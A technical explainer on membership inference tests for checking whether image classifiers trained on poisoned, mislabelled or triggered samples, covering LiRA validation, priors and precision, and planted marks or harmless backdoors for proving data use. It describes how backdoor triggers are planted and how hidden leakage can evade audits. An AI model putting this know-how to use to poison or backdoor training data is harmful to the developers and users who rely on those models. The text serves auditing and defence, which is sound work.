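A mislabelled image has a high loss and usually a long gradient. Suppose its gradient has length 20 and a typical one has length 0.5. Without a limit on gradient length, the mislabelled image affects the update 40 times as much as a typical image. With a limit of C = 1, it affects the update only twice as much, and the noise can hide much of its effect.

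Chen and colleagues trained with C = 1 and s = 1, which gave ε = 3.10 on the poisoned data. Accuracy on the dirty-label samples stayed at chance throughout training and the loss on them rose, so the model did not learn the false labels, though it did learn a small share of the clean-label poison. With ResNet50 and dirty-label poison, the AUC for clean images of the chosen class fell to 0.533, but accuracy on new images also fell, from 83% to 74%. Ordinary regularisation, which penalises large weights, lowered the AUC to 0.521 and left accuracy at 81%.

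The guarantee also limits how well an auditor can detect membership. When ε is 3.10, the true-positive rate for one sample can be at most about e^3.10 ≈ 22 times the false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no test can flag more than about 2.2% of the models that trained on the sample. A negative result on a mislabelled image would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the model trained on it.

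Chen and colleagues gave their dirty-label images random wrong labels, so the images did not teach the model a common rule. A set of 500 images with the same trigger and label would pull the weights in a similar direction at every step, and DP-SGD's guarantee for 500 samples together is far too weak to rule out a backdoor. DP-SGD might therefore stop the model from memorising each image but still let it learn the trigger.

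Tramèr and colleagues tried a less demanding defence, which caps each sample's loss. A cap of 1 greatly weakened their targeted attack but hardly affected membership inference without poison. A cap of 0.001 reduced ordinary membership inference almost to guessing, but it also lowered the model's accuracy by 4 points. Because such settings change what a test can detect, an auditor should ask whether the developer used them and, if so, train the shadow models in the same way.

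### The onion effect

A sample's exposure can change when a developer removes other samples. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) used 200,000 models to rank CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images by how often LiRA judged their membership correctly. The most exposed images were generally atypical, and some were mislabelled. The researchers then removed the 5,000 most exposed images and trained new models on the rest.

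At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, LiRA identified 1.5% of members in the full dataset. After the most easily detected images were removed, this share would have fallen to 0.1% if the remaining images had stayed as hard to detect as before. It fell only to 0.6%, because some images that had been fairly safe became easier to detect.

The effect was local. For ten images that became much more exposed, the tester's average advantage rose from 0.42 to 0.80 after all 5,000 were removed. Removing 25 images, chosen separately for each of the ten, produced more than half of that rise. For images with duplicates in the training set, removing one or two copies raised the advantage by 0.42 on average. For ten randomly chosen images, removing 25 others raised the advantage only from 0.34 to 0.42.

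Removing outliers seems to make other images easier to detect because it removes similar images that had made them harder to detect. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that the model has limited capacity to memorise and removing some outliers frees capacity for others. They replaced the 5,000 removed images with randomly labelled CIFAR-100 images, but these extra outliers did not make the remaining CIFAR-10 images any harder to detect.

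When an auditor tests poisoned samples one at a time, a negative result applies only to the exact training set used. Two crops of the same mislabelled horse image could both test negative, and one could become detectable after engineers remove the other and retrain. Unrelated mislabelled images probably do not hide one another much, so testing them separately is safer.

Without training more models, the auditor can check whether another sample is masking the suspect. If the pool includes each poisoned sample at random (design C), they can recalculate LiRA's accuracy on the suspect using only the models trained without that other sample. A sharp rise in accuracy means the other sample was masking the suspect. With 128 models, only about 64 lack any given sample, so small rises may be chance.

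### Direct measurements since 2025

Few recent experiments measure how strongly models memorise poisoned samples. Researchers more often assume that mislabelled samples are easy to detect and plant them for that reason. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* used 500 images and 64 models, with each image in the training data of half the models, and flipped every image's label to increase memorisation. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* added 300 mislabelled images to CIFAR-10 as examples of highly vulnerable members. The assumption is reasonable, but the first paper's results cannot show how much the false labels helped detection, because all 500 test images were mislabelled.

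*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) varied the share of false labels in CIFAR-100 and found that models became more vulnerable as that share grew. This result covers each model as a whole and does not separate the mislabelled images from the clean ones, which may also have become more exposed, as in the 2022 experiments.

Averages over a whole dataset can hide a very exposed sample. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) gives the extreme case of a model that reveals the membership of one sample perfectly and protects all the others. On a dataset of 50,000, that sample adds at most 0.002 percentage points to the true-positive rate. Aerni and colleagues tested five defences on the most vulnerable samples, adapting the attack to each defence, and found about ten times as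 much leakage as earlier evaluations had. Some of that increase came from the better attacks, so it does not measure how much easier unusual samples are to detect.

The closest direct measurement comes from Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*. They studied data sellers who alter images to raise the images' memorisation scores, and so their price. The most effective method treated each image as a matrix and replaced it with its pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse, which produces an unnatural picture, but kept the label the same. They estimated label memorisation from 100 models per run. The table gives the results for one network, VGG-11. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

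| Data | Score of unaltered images | Increase with 10 altered | With 100 altered | With 1,000 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| SVHN | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Models memorised each altered image less when there were more of them. Two other networks showed much the same pattern, though on MNIST one had the same increase with 10 altered images as with 100. One would expect this pattern if training on some altered images helps a model fit the others, even though these images shared only a type of distortion. Images with the same trigger and the same label have more in common, so I would expect memorisation to fall more steeply as their number grows.

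A score based on membership inference did not follow this pattern. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the increase in the score grew from 0.58 to 0.79 as the number of altered images went from 10 to 100. The score uses the model's output on a sample to estimate how likely the sample is to be a member, without comparing models trained with and without it. The score may therefore reflect what the model learned from the altered images as a group, which is the error an auditor makes by using design B to test one image.

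Do and colleagues also found that unusual samples are not always strongly memorised. Replacing images with pictures from another dataset, while keeping the original labels, raised label memorisation by at most 0.08. They also made small changes that push an image towards the boundary between two classes. With 10 altered images and ResNet-18, this changed three substitutes for the memorisation score, which need less compute, by between −0.03 and 0.01. Clean-label poison also uses small changes and correct labels, so it may be no easier to detect than clean data.

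None of these recent experiments used a shared trigger. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) shows theoretically that a learning problem's vulnerability to backdoors depends on how far the learner can memorise irrelevant data with arbitrary labels. But this result describes the learning problem and does not predict how much the model memorises each triggered image.

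Near-duplicates are the best available comparison for poisoned samples. Meeus and colleagues measured how much each training record lowered the model's loss on every other record. For a unique record, the most influential record was on average 9.1 times as influential as the next. For records with near-duplicates, the ratio was 1.3. They also trained 1,000 models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found an image whose near-copy had almost the same influence on it (0.6681) as the image had on itself (0.6680).

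An auditor can calculate the same ratio from a design C pool. A ratio close to 1, with both influences well above the sampling error, suggests that another poisoned sample is a close substitute for the suspect, and the auditor should test the two as a group. With 500 triggered images, each influence may be too small to measure, so design B is the better choice.

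## How is the test validated, and how often is a positive result right?

Before acting on a positive result, an auditor needs to know how often the test wrongly flags samples like the suspect, and how likely it is that a flagged sample was in the training data. The auditor can estimate the false positive rate by treating each shadow model in turn as the target, because the auditor knows what each one was trained on. This rate can't be measured directly on the real target, because its training data are unknown.

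### The validation protocol

The steps below adapt the protocol of *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* to a pool in which each poisoned sample is in a random half of the models (design C):

1. Pick one shadow model as the practice target.
2. Use the other models to fit the "in" and "out" curves for each poisoned sample, and score each sample on the practice target.
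3. Set the threshold from the other models only. For each of them, find the score that a chosen share of its non-members exceed, such as 0.1%, and take the median of these scores.
4. Apply this threshold to the practice target. Record the share of its members and the share of its non-members that the test flags.
5. Repeat with every model as the practice target, and report the average rates and their spread.
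6. Train a new pool with different random seeds and repeat the whole procedure.
7. Write down the test, the threshold and the label to be scored. Only then query the real target about the suspect.

The median in step 3 stops one odd model from setting the threshold. The auditor should also leave the practice target out of the curves when working out another model's threshold, or some information about the target leaks into that threshold. This takes more calculation but no more training. Step 6 is slow, since training one pool of 256 CIFAR-10 models took the researchers about 29 hours.

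In many published results, researchers skip step 3 and tune the threshold on the target's true membership labels. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* compared the two approaches on CIFAR-100, using five shadow models. LiRA was right 74% of the time with a threshold tuned on the target's labels and 67% with one from the shadow models. For RMIA, the figure fell only from 75% to 74%.

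Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% takes thousands of non-members. If 500 poisoned images are split evenly between members and non-members, each practice target has 250 non-members, and the lowest measurable rate above zero is 1 in 250, or 0.4%. The auditor therefore has to pool the scores from all the other models to set the threshold. With 128 models, there are about 32,000 non-member scores, of which about 32 should exceed the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate. These scores are not independent, because one badly trained model can raise 250 of them at once, so the auditor should estimate the uncertainty from the differences between models.

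The test is harder to validate for a single suspect sample. A set of 128 shadow models gives only 64 "out" scores for that sample, and as an earlier section showed, zero false alarms in 64 scores is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 7.9%. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models to measure rates of 0.1% for individual images. Pooling the suspect with other samples of the same kind needs fewer models.

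### Why error rates from clean samples do not carry over

*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a pooled false-positive rate is the average of the individual samples' rates. Those rates can differ very widely when all samples share one threshold. The table applies a single rule, "flag any likelihood ratio above 10", to the three invented samples from the previous section.

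| Sample | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, correctly labelled dog photo | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| One of 500 images with the red square | 0.13% | 1.8% |
| One horse mislabelled "dog" | 0.6% | 93% |

On the easy photo, the "in" and "out" curves overlap so much that the ratio hardly ever reaches 10. An auditor who validated the rule on such photos would expect a false alarm in about one in 57,000 non-member models, but the rate for the horse is about one in 170.

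Jälkö and colleagues fix this by rescaling each score:

t = sign(μ_in − μ_out) · (φ − μ_out)/σ_out

Here φ is the log-odds for the label, and the means and standard deviations come from the shadow models as in LiRA. If the normal curves fit, the non-member scores for every sample follow the same standard normal curve, so a threshold of 3.09 gives each sample a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In their experiments, pooling the raw LiRA scores overstated the average true-positive rate. With the rescaled scores, 64 shadow models came close to a reference figure computed with 4,096.

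True-positive rates averaged over a dataset do not carry over to individual poisoned samples. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Aerni and colleagues measured a true-positive rate of 4% across CIFAR-10, but 99.9% for the most exposed image. Randomly mislabelled images gave similar results to that image. The 4% figure would therefore greatly underestimate how often the test detects a single mislabelled horse, and it could overestimate how often the test detects one of 500 triggered images.

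An auditor should therefore measure both rates on held-out poisoned controls of the same kind as the suspect sample, and report mislabelled and triggered samples separately.

### Why accuracy and AUC mislead

Accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members treats a false accusation and a missed member as equally bad. AUC includes every threshold, even those with false-positive rates that no auditor would accept. Either measure can give the wrong test a higher score. On CIFAR-10 models trained by LiRA's original method, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* measured an AUC of 0.60 for a single confidence threshold applied to all images and 0.56 for offline LiRA. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the single threshold identified 0.1% of members, which is no better than guessing, while offline LiRA identified 3.3%.

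Engineers checking a clean-up care about the other end of the curve, where the test misses almost no members. *A Full-Pipeline Framework* compared tests on CIFAR-100, each set to miss only 0.1% of members. LiRA correctly cleared 2% of non-members, while a much simpler test, which applies one threshold per class to a measure of confidence, cleared 61%. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve on logarithmic axes so readers can see the low rates.

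### Members and non-members from different sources

Validation can also overstate a test's accuracy when members and non-members differ in some way unrelated to training. Suppose the members come from a stock-photo site that puts a watermark on 5% of its pictures, and the non-members come from elsewhere. The rule "flag any picture with the watermark" has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of zero. That true-positive rate is higher than LiRA's 2.7% on a well-trained CIFAR-10 model, even though the rule never queries a model. The trigger confound described earlier is the extreme case, with a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero.

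The remedy is to compare the membership test with the model-free baseline from the section on reference models, a classifier that uses only features of the samples themselves, such as sharpness, file size and compression. The auditor should evaluate this classifier on samples it was not trained on, at the same false-positive rate as the membership test, and count only the test's improvement over the baseline.

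With 250 members and 250 non-members, chance will usually put the baseline's AUC between 0.45 and 0.55. A higher value means the two groups differ. An AUC near 0.5 is some evidence that they don't, but it doesn't rule out a difference, because a feature found in only 5% of the members barely changes it. The comparison at a low false-positive rate would reveal such a feature.

Design C mostly avoids this problem. The risk is greatest when a developer supplies a list of training files and the auditor has to find non-members elsewhere.

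### What should differ between the shadow models?

The spread of the "out" scores should match the auditor's uncertainty about the target. An outside auditor does not know which clean images the developer used, so each shadow model should be trained on different clean data. If every shadow model uses the same clean data, or overlapping parts of one small pool, their outputs vary too little and the test looks more accurate than it is.

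Jälkö and colleagues measured this bias. When each model trains on N samples from a pool of N₊, the variance that comes from the choice of data shrinks by the factor

f = 1 − N/N₊

The simple correction divides the "in" and "out" variances by f. With the usual random halves, f is 0.5, so both variances double. For the mislabelled horse, this cuts the likelihood ratio from 197 to about 15.

The correct figure probably lies between the two. The simple correction assumes that all the variation comes from the choice of data, but some comes from random starting weights and needs no correction. On a set of census records, the simple correction overshot when each model used a large share of the pool. Jälkö and colleagues also tested a finer version, which trains models on two different shares of the pool to separate the two sources of variation. It was generally closer to the correct figure but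 required more training.

Engineers testing their own model know the rest of the training data, so they should keep those data fixed and change only the random seeds. *Lost in the Averages* (Guépin, Krco and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with the usual one, which averages over resampled training sets, for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on 10,000 images. An image counted as high-risk if LiRA's AUC on it was above 0.8 for the actual training set. The usual approach missed 40% of the high-risk images. An image that is unusual in one training set may be ordinary in another, so the average can hide a sample that stands out in the data the developer used.

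### From error rates to precision

Even a test with well-measured error rates can produce mostly false alarms if members are rare. With π for the prior, and TPR and FPR for the true- and false-positive rates,

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

The table works this out for 100,000 samples, with a true-positive rate of 2.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Prior | Members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
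|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 1,350 | 50 | 96% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 270 | 90 | 75% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 27 | 99 | 21% |

The test is the same in each row. At a prior of 1%, there are 99 non-members for every member, so even a test with a small false positive rate can flag more non-members than members.

The same rule is easier to use in the form of odds, where odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 75%:

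odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

A flag from this test has a likelihood ratio of 2.7/0.1 = 27. If the auditor has the target model's output for the sample, they can instead use LiRA's ratio for that output, which was 197 for the mislabelled horse. If the prior probability that the model trained on the sample is 10%, the odds before the test are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 197 gives odds of about 22 to 1, or a probability of 96%.

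The next table gives the probability of membership at three priors. The second row uses the heavier-tailed Student-t curve from the section on LiRA instead of LiRA's normal "out" curve, and the third uses the simple correction for a shared pool.

| Assumption | Likelihood ratio | 50% prior | 10% prior | 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curves, no correction | 197 | 99.5% | 96% | 67% |
| Heavier-tailed "out" curve | 36 | 97% | 80% | 27% |
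| Correction for a shared pool | 15 | 94% | 63% | 13% |

At a 50% prior, these assumptions hardly matter. At 1%, they decide whether the sample is probably a member or probably not.

The auditor can check the fitted ratios on the practice targets. If the ratios are correct, their average over non-members is 1, so at most 1 in 20 non-member scores can have a ratio above 20, and at most 1 in 197 a ratio above 197. If a larger share does, the curves make the evidence look stronger than it is.

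In their critical review of membership inference, Jebreel and colleagues ask for a precision of at least 95% at a prior of 10%. This requires a likelihood ratio of at least 19 × 9 = 171. The horse's uncorrected ratio of 197 narrowly meets this requirement, but a flag with a ratio of 27 does not.

Differentially private training can make such a standard impossible to meet. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) derives an upper limit on precision from the privacy guarantee. In the previous section's example, the guarantee limits a flag's likelihood ratio to about 22, so precision cannot exceed 71% at a prior of 10%, or 18% at a prior of 1%.

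### Which prior fits an auditor who has found the poison?

Privacy researchers recommend low priors because a training set usually covers a small part of the population. If someone picks a patient at random and asks whether a hospital's model trained on that patient's record, the answer is probably no. An auditor who has found a poisoned file in a dataset that the developer may have used starts with much stronger evidence that the model trained on it.

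An auditor can set the prior by breaking it into steps. Suppose the auditor estimates a 60% chance that the developer used the dataset, a 90% chance that the developer's copy already contained the file, and a 50% chance that the file survived filtering and sampling. The prior is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 27%. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 27 would raise it to 91%, and a ratio of 197 would raise it to 99%.

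If the developer's records show that it trained on the whole dataset, the prior may be above 90%, and the test adds little to that evidence. If the file came from a website with no known link to the developer, even 1% may be too high. The 10% and 1% priors in the privacy literature suit an auditor who has a suspicious file and no information about where the developer got its data, but they are too low for one who can trace the supply chain.

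The prior should not include evidence that the test also uses. Suppose the auditor became suspicious because the target model called the horse a dog. If the auditor raises the prior odds for that reason and then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio based on the same answer, they count one observation twice.

Searching through many suspects causes a similar error. If the auditor tests 500 unrelated non-members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there is a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. A positive result for the most suspicious file in a long list is therefore less trustworthy than one for a file chosen in advance. Poisoned files from one delivery are related, because the developer probably used most of them or none. This is a reason to set one prior for the whole delivery and test it as a group (design B).

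If the prior is disputed, the auditor can report the likelihood ratio with a table like the one above, so that readers can apply their own prior.

### LiRA under realistic conditions

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* is the most thorough check of how much these problems weaken the test in practice. The researchers trained 256 shadow models for each setting and used each one in turn as the practice target. With thresholds tuned on the target, the true-positive rates on CIFAR-10 were 10.3%, 2.7% and 0.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, for the three training methods in the table below (these results were given earlier, in the section on LiRA).

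They then set the thresholds from the other shadow models. The table shows the results for online LiRA. The number after the ± sign is the standard deviation across practice targets, and "Intended" is the false-positive rate the threshold was meant to give.

| Training method | Intended false positives | Actual false positives | True positives | Precision, 10% prior | Precision, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
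| Original | 0.1% | 0.10% ± 0.02 | 10.2% | 92% | 51% |
| Less overfitting | 0.1% | 0.19% ± 0.87 | 2.8% | 73% | 22% |
| The same, with transfer learning | 0.1% | 0.11% ± 0.06 | 0.6% | 37% | 5% |
| Original | 0.001% | 0.002% ± 0.003 | 4.0% | 99% | 95% |
| Less overfitting | 0.001% | 0.033% ± 0.466 | 0.2% | 91% | 67% |
| The same, with transfer learning | 0.001% | 0.017% ± 0.045 | 0.1% | 71% | 49% |

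A threshold set using the shadow models worked almost as intended on the original, overconfident models. On the models with less overfitting, the average false-positive rate was 33 times the intended 0.001%. At a 1% prior probability of membership, precision (the share of positive results that are correct) averaged 67%, with a standard deviation of 35 points, so it depended heavily on which model was the target.

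The 67% is the average of the precision on each practice target, and most of those targets produced few or no false positives. Putting the average rates from the same row into the formula gives a precision of about 6%. The gap suggests that a few models produced most of the false positives. A single model among the 256 with a false-positive rate of about 7.5% would be enough to produce both the average of 0.033% and the wide spread. A flag at this threshold is therefore good evidence for most targets but may be nearly worthless for a few, and the auditor cannot tell from the average which kind the real target is.

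Such a strict threshold is also hard to measure. Each practice target had about 25,000 non-members, and 0.001% of 25,000 is a quarter of one image. A threshold tuned on the target therefore had to sit above every non-member, which made its precision 100% by construction. Thresholds from different shadow models typically deviated from their median by 27% at this level, compared with 7.5% at an intended false-positive rate of 0.1%. A few hundred poisoned controls are too few for an auditor to set a threshold at 0.001%.

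These results are for clean images, so they are weak evidence about the true-positive rate for a mislabelled sample, which may be far higher. The problem with thresholds probably still applies, because differences between the target and its shadow models will shift the scores of poisoned samples too.

### Do repeated runs agree?

The same researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with different random seeds. In each run, they listed the images that LiRA correctly flagged in at least one model. They also ranked all 50,000 images by the median log-likelihood ratio in models trained on the image minus the median in models trained without it. The table shows how many images the runs had in common, out of those any run selected.

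| Selection | Two runs, on average | All 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at 0.001% false positives | 954 of 2,142 | 367 of 4,833 |
| Top 2.24% of the ranking | 816 of 1,426 | 368 of 2,280 |
| Flagged at 0.1% false positives | 4,239 of 8,454 | 2,748 of 18,132 |
| Top 10.38% of the ranking | 4,327 of 6,053 | 2,749 of 8,101 |

The set of flagged images varied widely between runs. At the stricter threshold, only 7.6% of the images flagged in at least one run were flagged in all 12. The rankings were steadier, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. About 90% of the images that dropped out of the top 1% stayed in the top 6%.

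One unusually confident model can push an image over a threshold, but it barely moves a median over 128 models. Small changes to the method made the flagged sets even less stable. When the researchers combined runs with four different changes, including another network design and transfer learning, the share of flagged images common to all runs fell to 2.5%.

An auditor tests one fixed target, so the part of this instability that comes from variation between training runs does not apply. The researchers point out that such variation does not make a particular deployed model safe. But *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* found that repeating the same attack on the same target can also flag different members, because the tester builds the attack with some randomness. The auditor should therefore test the suspect with at least two separate pools and report the likelihood ratio from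 each. Ratios of 150 and 250 would support the same conclusion, even if a threshold of 200 fell between them. Ratios of 3 and 300 would mean that the shadow models are too few or too variable to settle the question.

### The loss ratio as a warning sign

The researchers also tried to predict quickly whether LiRA would work on a model by dividing the model's average loss on new images by its average loss on training images. Across 41 settings, this loss ratio had a rank correlation of 0.78 with LiRA's true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives, and LiRA was much less effective on models with a ratio below 2.

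The explanation is that an overconfident model, which gives its training samples probabilities very close to 1, has a tiny loss on them and treats new samples differently. In a mathematical analysis, *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that the tester's advantage grows as the target model's confidence rises further above its accuracy. The advantage shrinks when the labels are hard to predict or when limited training data leave the model uncertain, because its outputs for training samples and new samples are then more alike.

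The loss ratio is only a rough guide. The original CIFAR-10 models had a ratio of 71 and a true-positive rate of 10.3%, while the original CIFAR-100 models had a ratio of 10 and a true-positive rate of 15.8%. A low ratio can also come from a model that has learned too little. Because the ratio is an average over the dataset, one memorised poisoned sample among 50,000 would hardly change it. A high ratio suggests that the model exposes many of its training samples. If the ratio is low, the auditor should expect unreliable thresholds and weak evidence from negative results, but the model may still have memorised the suspected sample.

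### May an audit assume more than an attacker knows?

Aerni and colleagues argue that a privacy test should examine the worst case, looking for the most exposed sample with the strongest available attack, because low average leakage doesn't help someone whose own record leaks. On this view, an audit may assume knowledge that no outsider has, because it is meant to find out how bad the leakage could be. In one experiment by Guépin and colleagues, knowing the rest of the training set raised the tester's average AUC from 0.601 to 0.792.

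The two sides partly agree. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* accepts LiRA for finding an upper limit on leakage, but objects to treating that limit as the ordinary risk. LiRA's defenders are right when the goal is to measure what a training method could reveal, and the prior does not affect that measurement. Engineers testing their own model can also fairly set the threshold on the target model itself, provided they measure the error rates on different samples.

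The reply does not help an outside auditor who wants to show that a developer trained on a particular file. The extra knowledge would include the target's membership list, which is what is in dispute. This auditor has to set thresholds using shadow models, choose a defensible prior and calculate the precision from them.

An outside auditor can make poisoned images after the developer has finished training, so these images are certain to be non-members. Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 of them with the same trigger and label as the suspect, and rescales their scores using shadow models that did not train on them. A threshold meant to give 1% false positives should flag about 10. If it flags 40, the target model differs from the shadow models, and the auditor should raise the threshold before testing the suspect.

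All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the model to mislead the test. Chen and Pattabiraman (2024) showed in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* that deliberately hidden leakage can escape a standard audit.

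## Can marked samples be planted so that the false-positive rate is known?

A data owner who plants a random mark before publishing can prove a limit on the false-positive rate of a later test without training any shadow models. The owner draws the mark from a list of equally likely marks and leaves the others unused. A model that did not train on the data can respond more strongly to the planted mark than to the others only by chance, with a probability that depends on the length of the list.

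### Why a shadow-model error rate is only an estimate

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) considers a data owner who wants to convince a judge that a developer used their data. The owner must show that the test has a low false-positive rate, meaning that it would rarely flag a model trained without the sample. To measure that rate directly, they would have to repeat the developer's training many times without the sample. For a large commercial model, the owner doesn't know the rest of the training data or the training procedure, and couldn't afford the runs.

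Shadow models substitute for those missing runs, so the error rate they give is only as accurate as their match to those runs. As the previous section showed, thresholds set with shadow models can produce far more false positives than intended.

A counterexample from Zhang and colleagues shows that testing the target on known non-members does not establish the false-positive rate for the suspect sample. Suppose that half of the models trained without the suspect have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while all of them have a loss of 1 on every other non-member. A test that flags losses below 0.5 has a false-positive rate of 50% for the suspect, but an auditor who measures the rate on other non-members gets zero. For the same reason, the poisoned images that an auditor makes after training, which the previous section recommended as a check, can expose a badly set threshold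 but cannot prove the error rate for the suspect.

The objection is strongest when an outsider tests a large model. Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference when the tester controls the training and can rerun it, as engineers can with their own classifier. An outsider testing a small image classifier falls between these cases, because they can train hundreds of shadow models but cannot be sure how well these match the target. The outsider's result may justify rejecting a supplier's data, but it is weaker support for a public accusation.

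### Ranking one mark among many

The test that Zhang and colleagues recommend has four steps:

1. Make a list of n possible marks, such as random nine-digit numbers.
2. Draw one at random, add it to the data and publish.
3. Once the developer has released a model, measure the model's loss on every mark in the list.
4. Flag the model if the planted mark has one of the k lowest losses.

The false-positive rate is then at most k/n. If a model did not train on the planted mark, that mark is equally likely to be any of the n, because the draw did not depend on the model. Only k marks can occupy the k lowest places, so the chance that the planted mark is among them is at most k/n, however the developer trained the model. For example, if the model did not train on the planted mark, the chance that it ranks first of 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. Ties must count against the owner, because otherwise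 a model that gave every mark the same loss would rank them all first.

A model might still behave oddly on one mark, as in the counterexample. That would cause a false positive only if the draw picked that mark, and the limit of k/n already includes that chance.

The probability that a flagged developer is innocent depends on the prior and the true-positive rate as well as the false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. If the test detects half the models that trained on the mark, for example, a flag raises the probability that the developer trained on it from a prior of 1% to 83%. The random draw establishes only the false-positive rate. The owner has to estimate the true-positive rate by training models on marked data, so there is no guaranteed limit on how often the test misses a model that trained on the mark.

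### When the guarantee holds

The owner must draw the mark at random before publication. An author cannot treat the published version of an article as a random choice from its drafts, because the final version is usually more polished and a model may assign it a higher probability for that reason. The owner may also have to prove that the draw was fair, for example by depositing the list and the chosen mark with a third party beforehand.

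Publishing the mark must not change anything else in the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained without the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because reviews, news stories and encyclopedia pages repeat the name. A mark should therefore be meaningless, and preferably placed where only automated data collectors will read it, such as the hidden code of a web page. The unused marks should stay private, because if a developer trains on them, they may outrank the planted one and hide a real use of the data.

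Finally, the owner must fix the score and threshold before testing and count every test, because false alarms add up across separately marked documents as they do across a long list of suspects.

### Random marks in text and images

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, added the same random string to many documents and compared a model's loss on it with its loss on other random strings. Marking more documents strengthened detection, but only slightly beyond about 200. Longer strings also helped, because an average over more characters varies less. The mark weakened as the rest of the training data grew, unless the model grew too.

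The planted string often had a lower loss than every comparison string, so Wei and colleagues reported how many standard deviations its loss was below the comparison average. Converting that distance into a very small probability requires assuming a normal distribution, and as with LiRA, it is uncertain whether that assumption holds in the tail. Using the planted string's rank avoids the assumption but cannot give a probability below 1 in n.

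The random draw can be simpler for images. Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, calculate a faint pattern for each image, then make one version with the pattern added and another with it subtracted. The owner tosses a coin to choose which version to publish and keeps the other. Later, the owner queries the model with both and records which one gets the higher membership score. If the model did not train on the published images, the published version scores higher half the time.

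Ten wins out of ten would occur by chance 1 time in 1,024, so they are about as strong as evidence as ranking first among 1,000 marks. With 100 pairs, at least 65 wins would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. The membership score can come from any test, because a poor score makes detection harder but cannot raise the false-positive rate. Huang and colleagues used the model's confidence on slightly altered copies, which requires no shadow models. They also developed a version that checks the pairs one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough, while keeping the false-positive rate under a chosen limit.

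With a limit of 5% and only the predicted labels, they got these results:

| Share of training data marked | CIFAR-10 models detected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8 of 20 |
| 2% | 11 of 20 |
| 5% | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 20 of 20 |

On CIFAR-100, marking 1% of the training images let the test detect all 20 models trained on them. The test flagged none of the 20 models trained without the marked images. By the calculation used earlier for shadow models, zero in 20 is consistent with a true false-positive rate as high as 23%, so the evidence for the 5% limit is the proof, not this count. *RepoMark* (2025) applies the same idea to code by publishing one of several equivalent versions of each file. It does not use a backdoor because a repository may have too few files for one to work.

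### Harmless backdoors as marks

An owner can also plant a backdoor in their own data and check whether a model has learned it. In *Membership Inference via Backdooring* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2022), the owner adds a small pattern to some samples and gives them all the same chosen label. After the developer releases a model, the owner adds the pattern to new samples and measures how often the model assigns them that label (the attack success rate).

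The test assumes that, with K classes, a clean model gives the chosen label at most 1/K of the time. If m queries give a success rate of α, the owner flags the model when

√(m − 1) · (α − 1/K) > t · √(α(1 − α))

where t is the 95th percentile of Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With 30 queries, t is about 1.70. For ten classes, the threshold is then 23.3%, which in practice means 8 of the 30 answers. The experiments gave these success rates:

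| Data | Samples marked | Share of training data | Threshold | Trained with marks | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.1% | 23.3% | 39.6% | 9.9% |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 157 | 0.1% | 10.7% | 87.2% | 0.1% |
| Locations | 8 | 0.2% | 14.1% | 68.9% | 0.9% |

Marking 0.1% of the data was therefore enough on two of the datasets. At a success rate of 39.6%, a test with 30 queries would detect the CIFAR-10 model about 95% of the time. However, the success rate on CIFAR-10 varied with the choice of label, from 26.6% to 56.6% across five other labels. At 26.6%, the same test would detect the model only a little over half the time.

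The test's weak point is its assumption that clean models satisfy the null hypothesis. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) object in *Data Taggants* that earlier backdoor marks came with no proof of this. Some patterns trigger a label even in clean models, as the tennis ball did in an earlier section. If a clean model gave the chosen label to 30% of the marked images, the test would wrongly flag it 72% of the time.

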